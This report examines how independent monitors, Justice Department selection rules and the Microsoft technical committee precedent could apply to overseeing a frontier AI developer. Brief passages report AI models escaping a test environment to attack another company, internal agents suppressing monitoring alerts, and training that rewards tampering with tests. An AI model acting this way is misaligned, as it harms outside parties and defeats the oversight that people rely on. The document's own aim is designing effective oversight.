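# Technical expertise and review schedules for an independent safety monitor of a frontier AI developer

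## What a corporate monitor does, and what one would have to judge at an AI developer

A corporate monitor is an outsider whom a company pays to check whether it is keeping the promises it made to settle a criminal or civil case, and to report the findings to the authorities. A prosecutor or court usually requires the monitor as a condition of the settlement, typically for a few years. The monitor is most often a lawyer, who hires accountants and other specialists as needed. Barkow, Barofsky and Perrelli (2019), in *The Guide to Monitorships*, count Apple, Avon and Western Union among the companies that have had one.

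Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the kinds of lawsuits and investigations that have led to monitorships in other industries. How much good a monitor would do at such a company would depend on whether the monitor could understand its technical decisions well enough to judge them and would review them often enough to catch a bad one in time.

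### How a company comes to have a monitor

A monitorship can begin with a conviction under a plea agreement, in which the company admits a crime and a judge sentences it, with the monitor as one of the terms. According to a 2018 article on compliance monitoring from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), the first recognised monitorship in a federal criminal settlement dates to 1995, when a court sentenced the utility Consolidated Edison for disclosure failures after a steam-pipe explosion.

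Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges and drop them later if the company meets set conditions. Prudential Securities signed what some lawyers regard as the first of these in 1994, after the Justice Department investigated it for fraud in selling an oil and gas fund. The company had to take an "independent ombudsman" onto its board for three years, and the ombudsman reported to the department every quarter. That was a year before the Consolidated Edison case, so the job seems to be slightly older than its name. Under a non-prosecution agreement, the government files no charges, or drops them, while the company meets similar conditions.

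Court orders in civil cases also create monitors, usually on terms the two sides have negotiated. In 2012 the federal government and 49 states settled with the five largest US banks over how the banks had serviced mortgages and foreclosed on homes. The settlement was worth $25 billion and required the banks to meet more than 300 servicing standards. Joseph A. Smith Jr., North Carolina's banking commissioner, served as monitor for three and a half years and hired what one account called "a small army of professionals" to check compliance.

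The company pays for all of this, which is an obvious weak point. The main protection is that the monitor owes the company nothing in return. Even a monitor who is a lawyer has no attorney-client relationship with the company, and both the Justice Department's memoranda on monitors and the American Bar Association's standards rule out any affiliation with it for at least a year after the monitorship ends. Budgets can still distort the choice of monitor. Thomas Perrelli, who has monitored Citigroup and the for-profit college operator Education Management Corporation, points out in the guide by Barkow and colleagues that candidates have to compete on budget before they can know what the work involves, so the lowest bidder may be the least candid.

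### From work plan to certification

The monitor begins by writing a work plan that sets out what the monitor will examine, how and when. Education Management, the state attorneys general and Perrelli had 60 days to agree on theirs. The plan covers which documents and computer systems the monitor needs, whom the team will interview, whether the team will check everything or a sample, and how serious a lapse must be before it counts. Perrelli also asks whether the monitor is reviewing policies and procedures or outcomes, which matters a great deal for AI.

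The team then carries out its first review. In a bribery case, the source of much of the standard practice, it reads policies and past audit reports and interviews people from senior executives down to sales staff. Forensic accountants check a sample of suspicious payments against the company's rules. Some monitors file invented complaints with the company's ethics hotline, in several languages, to test how it handles them. A monitor can generally get any document not protected by legal privilege. Interviews cause more friction, because companies want their own lawyers in the room and monitors don't always agree.

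The first report mostly describes the state of the company and the monitor's methods. Perrelli cautions that a monitor often needs six months to a year, or longer, to make reasonable judgements about a company's approach to compliance, and that even those are provisional. The monitor recommends changes, which the company must adopt under some agreements, such as a 2018 deferred prosecution agreement with Panasonic's in-flight electronics business. Follow-up reviews test whether the changes have taken hold. At the end, the monitor states in writing whether the compliance programme now works, a step lawyers call certification. Companies know the end date, and Perrelli has seen cooperation decline in the final year as they try to "wait out" the monitor. If violations recur, the authorities can often extend the term.

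Between reports, a monitor commonly holds a weekly status call with the company. The monitor should normally raise a serious lapse with the company before writing it up, so that the report can include the fix. But prosecutors and judges act on the formal reports, which are expensive to produce. Perrelli says that governments would probably ask for fewer if they knew how much work went into each one. Anyone who wants more frequent reports from a monitor at an AI company has to account for that expense and work.

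The Justice Department's basic memorandum on monitors, from 2008, says that the monitor's mandate is to reduce the risk that misconduct recurs and "is not to investigate historical misconduct," as NAAG notes. A monitor examines past decisions for evidence of how the company will make future ones.

### How developers make and release a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it behaves. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, engineers run a program that has the model predict each next token (a short word or a piece of one) in enormous amounts of text and other data. For every prediction, the program computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program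 then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats this for weeks or months on many thousands of chips. Engineers watch the penalty fall throughout the run. They can learn from it how well the model predicts text, but very little about whether the model could find a security flaw in a bank's software.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which staff set the model tasks, such as fixing a bug or operating a computer. A grader, often another program, scores its attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Staff make consequential choices about which tasks to use, how to grade them, and what the model can access while it practises. If the grader checks only whether software passes its tests, the training will also reinforce tampering with the tests.

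During training, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a given point. Developers run evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it tends to behave, on selected checkpoints, some in the middle of training and more towards the end. To learn what a malicious user could do with a model, testers often have to switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse, so the testing itself can be dangerous. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing, one of them not publicly released, escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

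A developer's staff often start using a model to write code and run experiments before outsiders have heard of it, sometimes giving it wide access to company systems. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). A review that began at public release would come too late to catch such problems during internal use.

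A developer can release a model to the public through a chatbot, through paid access for other companies' software, or by publishing the weights, which cannot be undone. After release, the developer may swap in a later checkpoint, loosen or tighten a safeguard, or connect the model to new tools. Any of these can change what users are able to do with the model, even if the product keeps the same name.

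The stages overlap, so while one model is on sale, its successor may be in reinforcement learning and the one after that in pre-training. This means a monitor's evidence can be harder to recover than a bank's records. Last year's payments are still in the bank's ledger, but a checkpoint from last spring is available only if someone kept it, along with the test settings and the software that ran the tests.

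### Three judgments

At a frontier AI developer, a monitor would have to decide whether an evaluation shows what the company says it shows, whether a training decision was reasonable, and whether a release should have gone ahead.

Suppose a developer's model breaks into a practice computer network on 12 of 100 attempts. The company writes that the model "usually fails" and rates the danger as low. A lawyer on the monitor's team can confirm that the number is 12 and that the right manager signed the form, but this doesn't establish whether the result is reassuring. An attacker can try again, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.88^10, or about 72%. The evaluators may also have given the model too little time or poor tools, or counted refusals as failures, any of which would make 12 too low. The monitor's team needs someone who knows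 enough to ask about retries and refusals and can rerun the test.

Suppose that in the third week of reinforcement learning, engineers notice that some agents are reaching the internet when they shouldn't. They can stop the run, which would be very expensive, or patch the leak and carry on. To judge their decision, the monitor has to reconstruct what the engineers knew that week, what stopping would have cost and what a careful competitor would have done. In a real dispute of this kind, California alleges in its Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI continued tests and experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. OpenAI has replied that every major AI lab has run into the same problem. Such decisions are harder to judge than bribery, because an accountant who finds a payment to an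 official can check it against a statute, but there is no equally settled rule for when to halt a training run.

The release judgment involves both of these and a commercial decision. For example, a model might score just under the company's own threshold for extra safeguards, and the chief executive might launch it on schedule because a rival is about to launch, even though the safety team asked for two more weeks of testing. The threshold may have been sensible, and the extra testing might have found nothing. A monitor who calls the launch wrong is replacing the company's view of acceptable risk with an outsider's, which goes well beyond checking compliance.

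That is why Perrelli's question about procedures and outcomes matters. A monitor with a procedural remit would check whether the developer ran the tests it promised, whether the right people saw the results and whether anyone overrode them. An experienced lawyer could do most of that, but this kind of monitor would catch only a company that ignored its own rules, not one that faithfully followed bad rules. Judging outcomes would require people who can build evaluations and find their flaws. Since a monitor's authority comes from the order or agreement, the prosecutors, company lawyers and judges who write it largely decide the remit, probably before any technical expert has joined the monitor's team.

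### Whether any AI developer has had a monitor

As of early December 2026, no prosecutor or court appears to have imposed a monitor on a frontier AI developer over the safety of its models. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily agreed to admit outside evaluators.

Florida has come closest to asking for such a monitor. In late September its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sought a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without "independent third-party safeguards and approval", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). In one respect this goes further than a monitorship, since monitors report and recommend but do not normally license a company's products. The judge had not ruled when FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* appeared, and no ruling seems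 to have followed. Uthmeier's office also opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. It concerns ChatGPT's alleged part in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, so a settlement might well produce a monitor who examined how a chatbot handles violent users but never looked at a training run. Uthmeier also wants legislation. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* describes a proposal to impose monitorships on companies whose chatbots take part in crimes.

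Other states are earlier in the process. Eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI on 14 October over ChatGPT's risks to children and other vulnerable users (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). California sued in November, and Delaware has served OpenAI with a subpoena.

Two recent cases come close to being counterexamples. Meta, which trains large AI models, agreed in August to a proposed settlement with 51 attorneys general under which an independent auditor would oversee its compliance, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The settlement, which needed a court's approval, concerns teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook, with terms such as time limits and night-time blocks. In the bankruptcy of Character.AI, a chatbot company, Nguyen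 (2026) announced a "court-appointed monitor" in *Keeping Kids Safe*, a release from Oregon's Department of Justice. But the court ordered a consumer privacy ombudsman, whose task is to review the proposed sale of users' conversations and personal data and recommend safeguards before the sale goes through.

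## How the US Justice Department chooses monitors

If a federal criminal case against an AI developer ended in a settlement, Justice Department prosecutors would decide whether the company needed a monitor and help choose one. They would follow internal memoranda that senior officials have rewritten several times since 2008. Most of the changes concern how often to require a monitor, and the rules on who may serve have changed much less. Those rules have always allowed but never required the monitor to be an engineer or scientist.

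### The memoranda, 2008 to 2026

Until 2008, individual prosecutors chose monitors without formal guidance, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq (2008). Then it emerged that John Ashcroft, a former attorney general, would collect between $28 million and $52 million for an eighteen-month monitorship, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *DOJ Establishes Guidelines for Corporate Monitors* (2008). Congress scheduled hearings, and the department issued its first guidance on the eve of Ashcroft's testimony, according to WilmerHale's *Department of Justice Issues Guidance Regarding the Selection and Use of Monitors* (2008).

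Craig Morford issued the guidance while he was acting deputy attorney general, the department's second-ranking post. In *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements*, Morford (2008) told prosecutors to weigh a monitor's benefits to the company and the public against the cost and the disruption to the business. He also moved the choice of monitor from individual prosecutors to committees, with final approval from the deputy attorney general's office. Every later revision has kept that arrangement.

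In 2018 Brian Benczkowski, head of the Criminal Division, tightened the test for imposing a monitor. The Department of Justice's *Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* directed prosecutors to favour one only where there was a demonstrated need and a clear benefit relative to the projected cost. Benczkowski said that about one in three corporate settlements over the previous five years had included a monitor, according to a summary on JD Supra.

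Lisa Monaco, deputy attorney general under President Biden, removed that tilt in memoranda of October 2021 and September 2022, which told prosecutors to apply no presumption for or against a monitor. The second memorandum also ordered every part of the department that settles corporate criminal cases to adopt a public selection process. *Revised Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Polite, 2023) implemented her approach by listing ten factors for prosecutors to consider.

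The tilt against monitors returned under President Trump. Galeotti's *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (2025), issued on 12 May, cut the ten factors to four and added controls on monitors' spending. The law firm Benesch concluded that the department would probably use monitors less. In March 2026 the department went further with its first enforcement policy for all corporate criminal cases. Prosecutors will not require a monitor at a company that reports its own misconduct to the department and cooperates fully, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). Galeotti's memorandum still seems to govern the choice of monitor in Criminal Division cases, since it deals more with selection than with charges and penalties.

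| Memorandum | When to require a monitor | Candidates | Period after the monitorship in which the company may not hire the monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morford, 2008 | Where appropriate, weighing benefit against cost | At least three, where practicable | One year |
| Benczkowski, 2018 | Only where need and clear benefit justify the cost | Three | Two years |
| Polite, 2023 | No presumption; ten factors | Three | Three years |
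| Galeotti, 2025 | Four factors, plus the benefit beyond what executives' own certification provides | Three to five | Two years |

### From nomination to approval

Under Galeotti's memorandum, the prosecutors on a case need their supervisors' approval and the agreement of the head of the Criminal Division before they can require a monitor. The company then nominates three to five candidates, normally about 20 business days after signing the settlement, and states its first choice. The prosecutors and their supervisors interview every candidate. If they find someone unqualified, the company has another 20 business days to propose a replacement, and if it stalls, the prosecutors can look for candidates themselves.

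The prosecutors recommend one candidate to a standing committee of four: the Criminal Division's principal deputy, the deputy who supervises the section handling the case, the chief of that section and an ethics official. After the committee votes, the head of the division records agreement or disagreement but cannot pick or veto a candidate alone. The deputy attorney general's office makes the final decision.

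Galeotti's target for the whole process is 60 business days, or twelve weeks. Benczkowski and Polite wrote "sixty (60) days". In that time, an AI developer could finish one round of reinforcement learning and start another before the monitor had written a work plan.

Nobody involved in choosing a monitor needs technical training. Prosecutors could bring a government scientist into the interviews, though Galeotti doesn't ask them to. A committee of prosecutors can tell a good bribery lawyer from a mediocre one, but it would have much more trouble judging the quality of a machine-learning researcher's published evaluations.

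The conflict rules would also be harder to satisfy in AI than in most industries, because many of the people best able to judge a frontier developer's work have been its employees. Under Galeotti's memorandum, candidates must certify that they have not worked for the company in the past two years, hold no interest in it and have no relationship with its employees, officers or directors. An engineer who left three years ago but kept her shares would not qualify. The company must also promise not to employ the monitor for two years after the monitorship ends, and Galeotti defines "monitor" to include the whole team. An engineer who joined a three-year monitorship therefore could not work for that developer for five years.

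Polite's rules were stricter. The ban lasted three years and explicitly covered the monitor's firm and everyone assisting. The rules also counted past employment from any time, not just the previous two years, although candidates could disclose an old connection and let prosecutors assess it. Such rules make sense because someone hoping for a job at the company has a motive to go easy on it. But they restrict engineers more than lawyers, because a law firm barred from one client has hundreds of others, while only a handful of companies train frontier models.

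### What the rules ask of a monitor's expertise

Morford wrote that lawyers may have skills suited to the job, but that "accountants, technical or scientific experts, and compliance experts" may have skills more appropriate to a given agreement. This leaves the prosecutors and the company to discuss which skills the job needs. He also wrote of choosing a "person or entity", so in principle the department could appoint an organisation that tests AI models.

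The later memoranda list what prosecutors should consider about each candidate, and the list has barely changed since 2018. One item is "experience and expertise with the particular area(s) at issue in the case". Whether this calls for technical knowledge depends on how prosecutors define the area. If a developer admitted misleading a government agency about the results of its safety tests, the area could be either the tests or honest dealing with regulators. A former prosecutor with no scientific training would be well qualified for the second. The same ambiguity arose in Boeing's 737 MAX case, in which prosecutors charged a fraud on the aviation regulator while the public worried about the safety of the aircraft.

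Other items on the list favor experienced lawyers. Prosecutors consider "past experience as a monitor", which few engineers have. They also consider whether the candidate has adequate resources, and a lawyer can meet that test by promising to hire specialists, as the lawyers who monitored several carmakers did. *Monitor Selection for Corporate Criminal Enforcement* (2023), a Department of Justice policy for US attorneys' offices, explicitly has prosecutors consider the qualifications of a candidate's team as well.

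The settlement agreement is the one place where technical expertise could become compulsory. Since 2018 the memoranda have called for each agreement to describe the monitor's required qualifications. Prosecutors could write into an AI developer's agreement that the monitor, or a named deputy, must have built and run evaluations of large models. If they require only "relevant expertise", the company can satisfy the agreement by nominating three lawyers. The memoranda are internal guidance and create no enforceable rights, so nobody outside the department could use them to insist on a better-qualified monitor.

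The Mondaq briefing described monitors in 2008 as "outside experts, usually lawyers", but gave no count. At Congress's request, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined deferred and non-prosecution agreements. *Corporate Crime* (Larence, 2009) presented GAO's preliminary observations that June. In testimony that November, GAO reported that companies had hired 42 people as monitors under these agreements, 23 of whom had previously worked at the Justice Department.

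That count is of limited use here. GAO sorted monitors by whether they had worked for the department, which is relevant to favouritism but only loosely related to their profession. The figure covers only the people in charge, not their teams, so a former prosecutor working alone would be counted the same as one with a dozen engineers. It also predates every monitorship of the past seventeen years.

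### Fees, scope, meetings and reports

For most of this history, prosecutors had only general instructions about cost. Morford hoped a narrow scope would keep the expense in proportion to the misconduct, and the 2023 policy for US attorneys' offices told prosecutors to consider the cost of the monitor's work where appropriate. Galeotti introduced firmer controls. Every agreement must cap the monitor's hourly rates. The monitor must submit a budget for the entire monitorship with the first work plan, including the number of staff and the hours they will need. Before each phase of review, the monitor must send an updated estimate, and work on that phase cannot start until the Criminal Division approves the estimate. Any spending above the approved amount needs written permission in advance.

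Galeotti sets no dollar figure for the cap. If an agreement set it at $1,000 an hour, the monitor could not match the pay of a senior researcher earning $2 million a year at a frontier developer. That pay comes to $1,000 an hour over 2,000 working hours, before benefits, overhead or a consulting firm's margin. The monitor would have to recruit people who earn less, such as academics and staff of non-profit testing groups, or people willing to take a large pay cut. Some of them are very good, so the cap would not make technical review impossible, but it would further reduce the number of candidates left after the conflict rules are applied. Rerunning a developer's evaluations also takes a lot of computing time, which the monitor would have to budget for or persuade the developer to supply.

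The total cost must also be proportionate to the severity of the crime, as reflected in losses and fines, to the profits of the business involved, and to the company's size and risk profile. These measures suit AI developers poorly. A developer that spends more on chips than it earns has no profits to measure against, however many people use its models. If its model broke into another company's computers but did little damage, the loss would be small even if the incident revealed a serious weakness. Prosecutors would have to rely on the risk profile to justify an expensive monitoring team.

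Morford wrote that a monitor's responsibilities should be "no broader than necessary" to reduce the risk that the misconduct recurs, and Galeotti kept that principle. A monitor appointed after a hacking incident could examine how the developer contains its models during tests. The same monitor would have little basis for examining whether the developer had properly tested a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, even if the same staff ran both sets of tests with the same flawed methods.

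None of these memoranda fixes how often a monitor must report. Morford wrote only that periodic written reports may be appropriate, so the requirement to report annually comes from individual agreements. Galeotti requires the company, the monitor and the government to meet together at least twice a year, partly to guard against monitors overreaching. Prosecutors and the company could therefore agree to monthly technical reports without departing from policy, but the cost would have to fit within an approved budget.

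Morford also created something close to an event trigger. An agreement can list types of new misconduct that the monitor must report directly to the government, and he advised doing so without telling the company when the misconduct poses a risk to public health or safety. This would cover a developer that hid a dangerous test result, but it might not cover one that reported the result and released the model anyway, because that may not be misconduct.

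### The 2025 test applied to an AI developer

In a hypothetical case, a developer's AI agents escape from a test environment and damage a hospital supplier's computers. Managers had known about two earlier escapes and kept testing. The company enters a deferred prosecution agreement, and prosecutors apply Galeotti's four factors to decide whether to require a monitor.

Prosecutors first consider the risk of another crime that would significantly affect US interests. Galeotti's examples include sanctions evasion, foreign bribery, tariff evasion and healthcare fraud. AI safety isn't among them, but he also lists offences detrimental to national security. A model that can break into a hospital supplier's systems could probably break into others, and the two earlier escapes suggest that the problem recurs. This factor favours a monitor.

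The next factor is whether another government body already provides enough oversight. Bank examiners can inspect a bank's books whenever they like, but no federal regulator has comparable powers over an AI developer's training runs, which also favours appointing a monitor. The company's lawyers would answer that Galeotti counts foreign regulators, and that European officials now supervise the company too.

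The third factor is the state of the compliance programme when the company settles, and it gives the developer a good chance of avoiding a monitor. Galeotti tells prosecutors to consider whether a company's voluntary use of outside consultants, auditors and other experts makes a monitor unnecessary. A developer that had already admitted outside evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to do, could point to them and to the dismissal of the managers who ignored the earlier escapes. Prosecutors would need to ask whether the evaluators can report to the government and whether the company can end their access, since a monitor's independence depends on both.

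Finally, prosecutors ask whether the company has tested its controls and whether new ones have been in place long enough to show that they work. For a bribery programme, a year of clean audits is decent evidence. For an AI developer it is much weaker evidence, because the controls were tested against last year's models. If the next model is better at finding security flaws, a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running software) that held for twelve months may soon fail. This factor should therefore favour a monitor for as long as the developer keeps training more capable models. A prosecutor without technical advice could easily take a year without incidents as proof that the controls work and count it against appointing a monitor.

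On balance, the four factors favour a monitor for this developer, mainly because of the earlier escapes and the lack of a regulator. Under the 2026 policy, however, prosecutors would not require a monitor, regardless of these factors, if the developer had promptly reported the escape to the department and cooperated fully.

### The argument over using fewer monitors

Galeotti criticises both the cost of monitors and their behaviour. When announcing the changes, he said that monitors "can create an adversarial relationship with the companies they monitor" (quoted in Anti-Corruption Report's *Assessing the Criminal Division's 2025 Take on Compliance Monitors*), and that they can stray from their task and interfere with business. He also argued that executives must already certify, under penalty of law, that their company has an effective compliance programme, which gives them a strong reason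 to build one without a monitor. According to Mayer Brown (2026), Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, counted the overuse of monitors among the problems the 2026 policy would address.

The complaint about cost is fair and, as Ashcroft's fee shows, much older than this administration. It is also reasonable to argue that companies have more reason to come forward if they expect to avoid a monitor, so the department hears of misconduct it would otherwise miss. With AI, a prompt report of an escaped model could do more good than a monitor who arrives two years later.

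People inside and outside the department have taken the opposing view. Monaco wrote in 2022 that strong corporate enforcement assures the public that there are not "two sets of rules", one for corporations and their executives and another for everyone else. Polite, following her, told prosecutors to consider a monitor wherever a company's controls were untested or inadequately resourced. In late 2025, Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ's monitorship policy six months in* reviewed the monitorships that companies had accepted in settlements and the department had ended early. It described the early endings as part of a "lighter-touch enforcement approach".

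The department's argument is weaker for AI developers than for companies that pay bribes. A company can report only the problems it has noticed. If its evaluations are badly designed, its staff may wrongly believe that a model is safe and so have nothing to report. An executive's certification has the same weakness, because the executive relies on the same evaluations.

The memoranda discussed here apply to federal criminal cases. The Department of Justice has separate principles for monitors in its civil settlements. Neither set binds state attorneys general, so a settlement with California or Florida could set its own terms for choosing an AI developer's monitor, such as requiring an engineer.

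## Technical committees at Microsoft and Google

Federal judges have already required software companies to accept engineers as overseers in antitrust cases. In 2002 a court in Washington set up a technical committee of a few software experts to check whether Microsoft was obeying an antitrust judgment. In 2025 the same court set up a larger one for Google's search business. Unlike in most monitorships, the specialists on these committees are themselves the appointees, and government lawyers decide whether to take the company back to court.

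The committees enforce competition duties, so their members check whether a company deals fairly with its rivals, not whether its products are safe. Their daily work is still close to what a monitor at an AI developer would have to do. They read source code, run their own tests and argue with the company's engineers about whether a technical job is finished.

### Three seats at Microsoft

In 2001 an appeals court upheld a finding that Microsoft had illegally protected the monopoly of its Windows operating system. Microsoft then settled with the federal government and nine states. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002) barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers for promoting rival software and required it to let users remove access to its own programs, such as Internet Explorer. Microsoft also had to license its communications protocols, the rules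 that a Windows desktop computer follows when it exchanges data with a Microsoft server. With those rules, another company could build a server that worked properly with Windows. The settlement gave Microsoft nine months to prepare for this licensing.

The plaintiffs jointly filled one seat on the committee, Microsoft filled another, and those two members chose the third. If they had failed to agree, the court would have chosen. Each side could object to the other's choice only for not meeting the requirements. Members and any staff they hired had to be "experts in software design and programming", so a lawyer who had never written software could not have served by relying on expert staff. Unless both sides agreed otherwise, members could not have worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the year before joining, and could not work for either in the two years after leaving. Datamation's *Stritter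 Completes Microsoft Overview Committee* names the first three members: Harry Saal, a software executive; Franklin Fite Jr., a former Microsoft executive; and Edward Stritter, a computer scientist, who took the third seat. Each had a renewable 30-month term.

Microsoft had to give the committee a permanent office on its campus in Redmond, Washington. Members could interview any employee, copy any document, and "study, interrogate and interact with" the company's source code. Microsoft paid for all of it, and if it thought a bill was too high, it had to prove that to the court. The U.S. Department of Justice described the members as "three full-time, on-site, independent enforcement monitors".

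Competitors and others could complain to the plaintiffs, to the committee or to Microsoft's own compliance officer, who had 30 days to resolve or reject a complaint. The committee investigated complaints, kept the complainant anonymous where that seemed wise, and met the compliance officer at least once to hear Microsoft's answer. If it found a complaint justified, it told Microsoft and the plaintiffs and proposed a remedy. It also reported to the plaintiffs every six months and had to notify them in writing at once if it suspected a violation.

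The committee could not enforce the judgment; only the plaintiffs could. The judgment barred the committee's work product, findings and recommendations from any enforcement proceeding, and its members could not testify. The likely reason is that Microsoft's engineers would speak more freely to people who could never appear as witnesses against them. But the government's lawyers would therefore have had to build any case from scratch, using their own right to inspect source code and interview staff.

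Nobody could have offered the committee's findings as evidence of a violation, but the judge overseeing the case, Colleen Kollar-Ketelly, still knew what they were. The plaintiffs regularly filed status reports with her that were full of the committee's test results. According to Arnao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search Antitrust*, the committee also met with her regularly.

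### Counting defects

Most of the committee's effort went into the protocol documentation, the written instructions that licensees needed to build compatible products. Microsoft had not systematically documented much of this technology as it was developed, so its staff were trying to describe years of accumulated software after some of the engineers who understood it had left the company.

The committee ran two kinds of test. In the first, its engineers built trial versions of the protocols from Microsoft's documents and logged every error and omission in the documents. In the second, they compared the documents with data that Windows computers and servers had exchanged, which Microsoft's laboratories in India and Redmond had captured. The second test went badly because the captured data covered only a small part of the protocols, as the committee found when it analysed the data in 2006.

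At first the committee gave Microsoft seven days to deal with a high-priority defect and 17 days for a medium-priority one. In February 2006 the plaintiffs agreed to a looser rule. Microsoft would have 60 days to fix any defect that blocked the committee's own work, and the committee would decide whether the fix was good enough. Microsoft promised its best efforts on other defects.

The first results under the new rule were poor, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2006), which the plaintiffs and Microsoft filed that May. The committee found that five of Microsoft's first 58 proposed fixes, about 9%, completely solved the problem. Microsoft added senior engineers and quality checks. About 35% of the next 17 fixes passed, then about 66% of the most recent 37.

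Microsoft's section of the same report includes a running count of open defects:

| Date in 2006 | Blocking the committee's work | Others the committee found | Found by Microsoft | Total open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 February | 68 | 507 | 42 | 617 |
| 16 March | 71 | 236 | 91 | 398 |
| 14 April | 76 | 238 | 96 | 410 |
| 8 May | 79 | 335 | 87 | 501 |

The total fell by more than a third in the first five weeks, almost entirely because Microsoft had marked 287 lower-priority defects as closed. The committee checked a sample of that year's fixes for defects of this kind and found that slightly under a third had fully solved the problem. If the sample was typical, about 190 of the 287 defects were not fully fixed. A monitor who could only read the company's figures would have reported rapid progress.

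A monitor that received a list of closed safety issues from an AI developer would likewise need someone on its team who could reopen a sample of them and test the fixes. The monitor also needs the right to decide when an issue counts as closed. The committee had that right for the defects under the 60-day rule but, in effect, lacked it for the rest.

By the spring of 2006, Microsoft had concluded that fixing defects one at a time would not produce acceptable documents in the foreseeable future. Robert Muglia, the senior vice president in charge of its server business, proposed rewriting much of the documentation. This time the company and the committee would first agree on a specification of what a good document had to contain. Microsoft was already doing something similar for the European Commission, and the committee had found the first two samples it reviewed vastly better than the existing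 documents.

The work took far more people than three experts. Arnao and colleagues report that the committee and its staff had grown to 40 by August 2006, with offices near Microsoft's sites in Washington state and in Palo Alto, California. In May 2006, Microsoft had more than 210 people working on the documentation, about five for each person on the committee's side. Over 150 of them were product engineers and programme managers. Microsoft's documentation programme grew from ten employees at the start to 800 by late 2008, though some of that growth came from the European case.

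### Looking at Windows before release

The committee also tested development builds and betas of Windows Vista, the successor to Windows XP, and of the Internet Explorer 7 browser. Microsoft supplied these versions, and the committee developed tools to examine them, aiming to find breaches while the products were still easy to change.

Internet Explorer 7, for example, had a new search box that Microsoft could have used to steer people to its own search engine. The plaintiffs studied the feature and discussed it with Microsoft months before it appeared in a public beta. They found that an upgrade kept the user's default search engine and set Microsoft's only if there was none. Users could also change the setting easily, so the plaintiffs closed the matter.

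One complaint about Windows Vista was that computer makers had too little freedom to customise what buyers saw when they first switched on a new machine. Microsoft gave the makers more flexibility while the plaintiffs were still investigating. Of the 21 complaints the federal government received between October 2005 and May 2006, this was the only substantive one, and the other 20 raised no issue about compliance. Since outsiders sent in so little of use, the committee's own testing must have supplied most of the evidence.

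Vista reached consumers in early 2007, more than five years after Windows XP, so the committee had plenty of time to examine each build. A monitor at a frontier AI developer would have less time, because it would have to review a major new product every few months.

### Why the oversight lasted until 2011

The judgment was due to expire in November 2007. The court could extend it once, by up to two years, if it found that Microsoft had engaged in "willful and systematic violations". The plaintiffs never alleged such violations. In 2006 they told Microsoft that the rewrite would take too long to finish within the existing term, and Microsoft agreed to extend the parts of the judgment that dealt with protocol licensing to November 2009. It also agreed not to oppose a further extension of up to three years.

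The stated reason was to give the licensing programme the full period of useful operation that the settlement had intended. In the 2006 agreement, Microsoft also promised to keep Muglia in charge and make him available to the judge. It offered licensees a full credit against royalties until their documents were substantially complete. In return, licensees had to report the errors they found, so more people tested the documents.

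The other federal provisions expired on schedule in November 2007, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2009). The rewrite continued, and Microsoft reported its progress to the court every month. The last set of new documents arrived in 2008, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2008). That left little more than a year for the committee to test them and for Microsoft to fix any defects the committee found. The parties extended the judgment again in 2009, and the oversight ended in 2011. By then the committee had found thousands of defects, and work that should have taken nine months had taken most of a decade.

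### What the committee achieved

Arnao and colleagues, who wrote their study as a blueprint for the Google committee, judge the Microsoft committee a success. They credit it with turning vague legal duties into measurable targets and catching problems long before anyone needed to go to court. The committee's engineers sometimes wrote documentation themselves, and Microsoft adopted it without change. Microsoft also began to document new protocols while building them, a practice that could continue after a judgment expires.

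Most of the sources for this verdict had a stake in it. The blueprint's contributors include employees of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google, and adMarketplace, an advertising company. Its account of the Microsoft years relies heavily on Himes, Nieh and Schnell (2021), in *Antitrust Enforcement and Big Tech*, and Jay Himes headed New York's antitrust bureau while it was enforcing the judgment. But the committee's effect on the documents is hard to dispute, because the defect counts and the two-thirds pass rate come from a report that Microsoft co-signed.

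In a later status report, quoted in InternetNews' *DoJ Says Microsoft Cooperating but Slow*, Microsoft's lawyers said that its existing documents already allowed other companies' products to work with Windows and fully complied with the judgment, and that it was adding overview documents only because the committee had asked for them. The wording of the judgment gives this some support. Microsoft had to make its protocols available "on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms", but the clause sets no standard for the quality of the documentation. The plaintiffs, the committee and Microsoft had to work one out over several years. If an AI developer's settlement called for "adequate" safety testing, its monitor would also have to help work out what that meant.

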